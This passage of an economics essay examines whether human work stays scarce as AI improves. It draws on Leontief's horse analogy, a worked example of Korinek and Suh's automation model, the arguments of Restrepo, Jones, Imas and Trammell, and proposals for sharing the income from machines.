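To cut its wage bill, the office has to rearrange the work so that 97 people can do it, perhaps when three retire. It may decide that saving $180,000 isn't worth the effort. If it did make the saving and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would fall by 1.5%, or $7.50 on a $500 policy, which they would hardly notice with ordinary inflation. If the software cost $30 a month per person, a fifth of the saving would go to the vendor.

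Staff can rarely take the saved time off, because their employer pays them to be in the office until five. Someone who finishes 14 minutes early gets another task or makes the current one last. Small pieces of saved time are also worth less to them than the same time in one block. Over 230 working days, 14 minutes a day adds up to about seven days of holiday, which most people would value, but only the employer can grant the time as days off.

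Larger savings would make this easier. If software saved 20% of everyone's time, a 100-person office could close on Fridays or employ 20 fewer people, and either would justify reorganising. Software that takes over a complete task has a similar effect, because a firm can stop paying for that work, as the freelancers' clients did.

Even then, whether customers or workers benefit depends on the market. Competition pushes firms to pass savings on as lower prices, but Jiang and colleagues found that it was also associated with longer working days. An office that closed on Fridays would risk losing customers to one that stayed open and charged less. Few firms will take that risk alone, which is one reason shorter hours have often come through laws and union agreements that also bound their competitors. American law made the 40-hour week standard in 1940 by requiring extra pay for overtime, and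 Dean Baker's proposal for a lower overtime threshold would apply the same method to the time AI saves.

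## Whether human work stays scarce as AI improves

Most office workers in these studies kept their jobs because AI took over only part of their work. If AI could do most or all of it, they could put the saved time to other use only if they could still do something well enough to be paid for it.

Earlier machines such as spinning frames and harvesters replaced muscle and dexterity, and people moved, often after a generation of hardship, into work that needed judgement, language or calculation. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought this option was disappearing. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that machines were starting to "take over the functions of the human nervous system", in services as well as factories.

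A bookkeeper who loses her job to software can't move to other desk work if the same software does that too. She could look for physical work, work in which customers prefer a person, or work that the law reserves for people. Robots could eventually do the physical work, and customers' preferences and laws can change, so it is hard to say which of these would last.

### Leontief's horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, expected that the human role in production "will decrease just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased". The number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak by 1960, according to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

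Horses also show that output per worker is a poor sign of how much workers are needed. If a farm harvests 100 tons with ten horses, and then the same amount with two horses and a tractor, output per horse rises from 10 tons to 50 as the horses become dispensable. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) gives the human example of telephone operators. A million long-distance calls once took several thousand operators and later took a few dozen, and calls per operator would be highest when only one operator was left.

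For a long time, though, new technology did not reduce the demand for horses. A horse towing a canal barge could move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, and trade grew enormously. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Motor vehicles broke this pattern because they eventually did almost everything a horse did, though someone who had studied the record in 1900 could reasonably have predicted that demand for horses would survive them too.

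Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, as Mokyr did with two colleagues in 2015. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but if the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles, so the horse is still useful. If haulage pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse's day is worth $1. If the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer will sell it. Comparative advantage means that people will always have something to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. People whose work paid less than that would be surplus labour of the kind Lewis described.

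Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, argue that people, unlike horses, are good at new and more complex tasks. American employment grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007, and they attribute about half of that to faster growth in occupations with new job titles. They also argue that when automation lowers pay, inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable than automating further, which restores the balance. This works only if automation hasn't become permanently easier to invent than new tasks. Amodei worries that it has, because a system with broad abilities could learn a new task about as quickly as a person.

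Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, point out that people like dealing with other people and, unlike horses, can own capital. Leontief himself had written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support workers' incomes. Owning capital and voting would protect people's incomes even if their work became worthless, so neither shows that human work will stay scarce.

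### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model production as many small tasks that are all needed but vary in complexity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. As technology improves, machines can handle more complex tasks. Either a machine or a person can do the tasks below the current limit, and only a person can do those above it.

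Automating more tasks has two opposite effects on pay. Higher output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but workers crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less valuable. Building more machines raises pay as long as people are still the bottleneck. Pay therefore depends on whether the number of machines keeps up with the number of tasks they can do.

A small example uses Korinek and Suh's formula with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. There is one worker and K machines, and each machine is as fast as the worker at any task it can do. If a is the share of tasks that machines can do,

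output = 1 ÷ [a² ÷ K + (1 − a)²] and pay = output² × (1 − a)².

These formulas hold until a reaches K ÷ (K + 1). After that, output is K + 1 and pay is 1, the same amount the worker would produce without machines.

| Tasks automated | Output, 4 machines | Pay, 4 machines | Labour share, 4 machines | Output, 16 machines | Pay, 16 machines | Labour share, 16 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
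| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% | 2.7 | 2.63 | 97% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 64% | 5.5 | 4.80 | 88% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 12.5 | 6.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 16.5 | 2.72 | 16% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 20% | 17.0 | 1.00 | 6% |

With one worker, four machines and 60% of tasks automated, each automated task gets 6.7 units of work (4 ÷ 0.6) and each human task only 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). The worker is the bottleneck and earns a lot. At 80%, every task gets 5 units, so the worker is no scarcer than a machine and earns the same. Moving from 60% to 80% cuts pay by 61%, even though output rises by a quarter and a fifth of the tasks still need a person. With sixteen machines, the same step raises pay by 30%. Once machines can do everything, extra machines raise output but no longer raise pay.

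Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the future:

- If machines take over a steady 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow with it.
- If they can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- If they can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly takes over a large block of tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, wages collapse early and start to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines for people to be scarce again.

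With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the collapse leaves wages about 64% below their initial level, although output eventually grows by 18% a year. The long-tail version is closest to a world in which AI does most intellectual work and people still do much of the rest. A recovery after nine years would come too late for many people who lost their income.

The dates follow from what Korinek and Suh assumed about AI, including Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Their simulations also assume that all workers are alike and can do any task, so nobody has to retrain. The general pattern is more useful than the dates. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which presents the same scenarios, concludes that economic policy should be adaptive because the path to AGI is uncertain.

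Two extensions change the outlook for wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, machines can't multiply indefinitely. When Korinek and Suh gave minerals a tenth of total income in the version with steady automation, wages peaked after about ten years instead of growing forever. If enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, were reserved for people, wages could keep growing even when machines were able to do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing part of its potential output.

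### Much better machines, and a smaller share

Sixteen machines in the table could equally be four machines that each work four times as fast. Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). If AI is going to take over a task, workers should hope it is vastly better at it than they are. A slightly better machine replaces the worker but hardly lowers the price, like the so-so technologies Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. A vastly better one makes the output almost free, and people spend the money they save on whatever is still hard to produce.

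Farm machinery has brought the cost of a pound of corn down to about 10 cents at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops, which still need a lot of human work. Computers are used almost everywhere, yet American businesses spend only about 4% of GDP on computer equipment and software. Jones concludes that if AI did coding and many other tasks at almost no cost, its share of GDP would be small and workers' share would rise. In the table, too, the labour share at 80% automation is 50% with the better machines and 20% with the others.

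Jones acknowledges that his argument needs some important tasks to remain human. If machines did everything, their owners would receive nearly all the income. He thinks that is far off, because it would take robots that could put in a drip or change a hospital bed, and customers who wanted robots to serve them. He also warns about the speed of change. English farm workers rioted in 1830, mostly in places with few other jobs, after threshing machines took away their winter work.

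As with software, pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. With sixteen machines, going from 40% to 80% automation cuts the labour share from 97% to 50% but more than doubles pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, think something similar has happened in the United States, where the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that more automation would still raise the average wage in the United States and eleven other rich countries.

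The possibility is sound, but the estimate is fragile. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1% fall in the labour share changes pay by

(labour share × ln k − 1) per cent,

where k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and capital of $250 per hour, pay rises by 2.3%, close to their American estimate of 2.4%. If capital is counted in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25 and the same formula shows pay falling by 1.8%. A real effect can't depend on the units.

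Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete. They expect wages to fall if the labour share falls because firms gain the power to raise their prices. Aum and Shin attributed about half of software's effect on Korea's labour share to higher mark-ups, so this exception may matter a good deal.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which AI can in principle do any work if it has enough computing power. Computing isn't free, because a data centre that does an accountant's work can't do something else at the same time. If the computing for an hour of accountancy costs $20, an accountant can earn up to $20 for that hour, because a client could get the same work from AI at that price. Human work still has value, but that value is set by the price of the computing that could replace it.

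Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. Machines eventually do all of it, because growth would stall if any part depended on a fixed number of people, though people may go on working alongside them. Supplementary work, such as crafts, literature, hospitality, design and the work of judges, isn't needed for growth. Some of it may stay entirely human, but the pay can't rise above the cost of the computing that would replace it. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power while wages level off, so the labour share falls towards zero.

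That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all the world's computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. By this crude measure, people are still much more plentiful than machines that could replace them, but office work may need far less computing than a whole brain provides.

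Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't end up worse off than before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they won't accept less outside it. His result differs from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations mostly because of the starting point. Restrepo's economy has no machines before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers already earn more because they work with machines. In the table, pay at full automation equals what the worker earned with no machines, which is much less than at 60%. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof weakens if production needs other scarce things. People in an AI-free zone would need land and buildings, and the rest of the economy would bid against them.

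If computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects pay to change gradually during the transition, as machines take over one task after another. If AI's abilities are the limit, workers with the last skill that machines lack would earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when a new system arrived.

Physical work might be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds to Restrepo's model the observation that walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than mathematics. In its example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of intellectual work. Machines take over the intellectual half of the economy after about 11 years and the physical half after about 92, and in between workers receive half of all income. The dates mean little, since the example economy has only half a million workers and its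 computing power grows by just 22% a year. But the example shows how people who lose intellectual work could move into physical work. How well they were paid would depend on how many others did the same, as it did for the handloom weavers.

### Goods people want from people

Human work might stay scarce where customers want a person to do it. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that performers are a misleading example of it. AI might be able to do most of a doctor's tasks, but patients would pay extra to have a human explain a diagnosis and comfort them. Unlike a horse, which was only a means of ploughing a field, a person can be part of what the customer is buying. If machines made everything else cheap, people could spend much more on services like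 these.

Imas and his colleagues tested this by asking people how much they would pay for an art print, with real money at stake. When only one copy existed, people would pay much more for a print by a human than for one by AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot, while that of the AI print stayed the same. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers want a connection with the artist. It also suggests that people pay extra for personal attention but little extra for goods that many people share. Imas says economists lack the data to judge how large the relational sector could become.

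His argument conflicts with Restrepo's assumption that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly and never gets tired, and doubts that you would insist on a human. If he is right, there is a limit to how high pay in the relational sector can rise, but there is no such limit if some people want a human whatever the alternative. Both could be right about different services, since hardly anyone would pay to watch robots play football just because they played better.

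Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) how even a mild liking for human services could keep the labour share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But as people approach the limit of ten, another car or television adds almost nothing. If L stays at 1 and each price reflects what one more unit is worth, human services take 12% of spending when K is 2, about half when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

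Trammell nevertheless thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero, mainly because the limit of ten won't stay fixed. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people kept inventing things that no number of horses could replace, such as cars and telephones, and spent their money on those. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation still account for only 1.1% of GDP. Advanced AI could invent new kinds of goods much faster.

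Human services also take time to enjoy. A concert takes up an evening, and as the other ways to spend it get better, some people will stay away even if the ticket is free. Beaches and historical artefacts will also stay scarce, and some machine-made goods will stay valuable because people use them to outdo each other. A company that doubles its spending on lawyers gains little if its opponent does the same, but either would be at a disadvantage if it stopped alone. Trammell adds that the people who would rather own another factory than hire another musician save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth and decide what the economy produced.

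The Mongolian example is persuasive evidence that people don't easily run out of wants. It is weaker evidence about the labour share, because people designed and built the cars and telephones, and labour kept receiving most of the income. Trammell's conclusion depends on machines making the new goods without people, which hasn't happened yet for any product when the whole supply chain is counted.

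### American pay and productivity so far

American statistics show little sign yet that AI is making human work less scarce. In the interview with Patel, Imas said that any effect is hard to see in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of the labour market, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior developers. He added that the share of people of prime working age with jobs was higher than at any time except around 2000.

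On its own, a falling labour share would be weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. The fall that Autor and Kausik describe ended in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and economists still disagree about how much of it comes from how statisticians count software. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be growing much faster than its long-run average of roughly 2% a year. The gains measured so far are small. Danish chatbot users saved about 3% of their time, and American firms that adopted coding agents finished at most 12% more work.

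Building data centres could lower the labour share even if AI replaces no workers. Chips lose their value within a few years, and the usual measure of the labour share counts the money needed to replace them as owners' income, as it does with software. More chips therefore lower the measured share, even if owners have no more to spend. Better evidence that AI is replacing workers would be a labour share that fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, while their output per hour grew faster than elsewhere.

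### Who owns the machines and the land

In the last row of the table, the economy with sixteen machines produces 17 and the worker earns 1. Output doesn't depend on scarce human labour at that point, so how much each household benefits depends on its share of the other 16. If every household owned an equal share of the machines, each would have 17 times what its work alone could earn. A household that owned no machines would have only its pay.

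Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, but two other models suggest that this depends on how scarce computing stays. Korinek and Suh think computing could earn very high returns until there is enough of it, then become an ordinary investment. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds that the owners of a fixed stock of computers can lose their rent if software keeps getting more out of each one. The rent lasts only while capacity limits what people can buy. Capacity still seems to be a limit for now, since Patel notes that Nvidia's H100 chips cost more to rent than they did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since.

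Cheap machine-made goods can also make other things more expensive. In Song's model, people divide their resources between automated goods, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. In one simple case, the total rent on land equals whatever people don't spend on automated goods. If they have 100 and spend 60 on automated goods, the rent is 40. If the price of those goods falls and people spend only 20 on them, the rent rises to 80, and landowners gain a large part of the benefit of automation. But if people buy so much more at the lower price that they still spend 60, the rent doesn't change. The price elasticity of demand therefore again helps determine how much of the gain landowners receive. Song's argument is theoretical and includes no data on actual rents.

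Researchers have proposed several ways to share the income from machines. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund for its citizens. Trammell would have the government use a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy company shares for everybody.

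Imas prefers shares to a monthly payment from the state. People can now sell their labour whoever is in power, but if they lived on government payments, a new government could stop them. Shares are property, which is harder to take away, but someone has to choose which ones to buy. A fund of today's leading AI companies would do badly if a little-known robotics firm took over their business. Redistributing only one kind of asset can also increase inequality. If one family has a house and a low income, and another has a high income and no house, dividing the house between them makes the richer family better off at the poorer one's expense.

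Timing is another difficulty. Imas says that shares would not produce much income within six months, whereas a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would work as soon as it became law. If wages fell as suddenly as they do in Korinek and Suh's five-year version, governments would have to rely on taxes and payments at first, because broad ownership takes years to build. Workers can put their savings towards it only while they still earn good wages.
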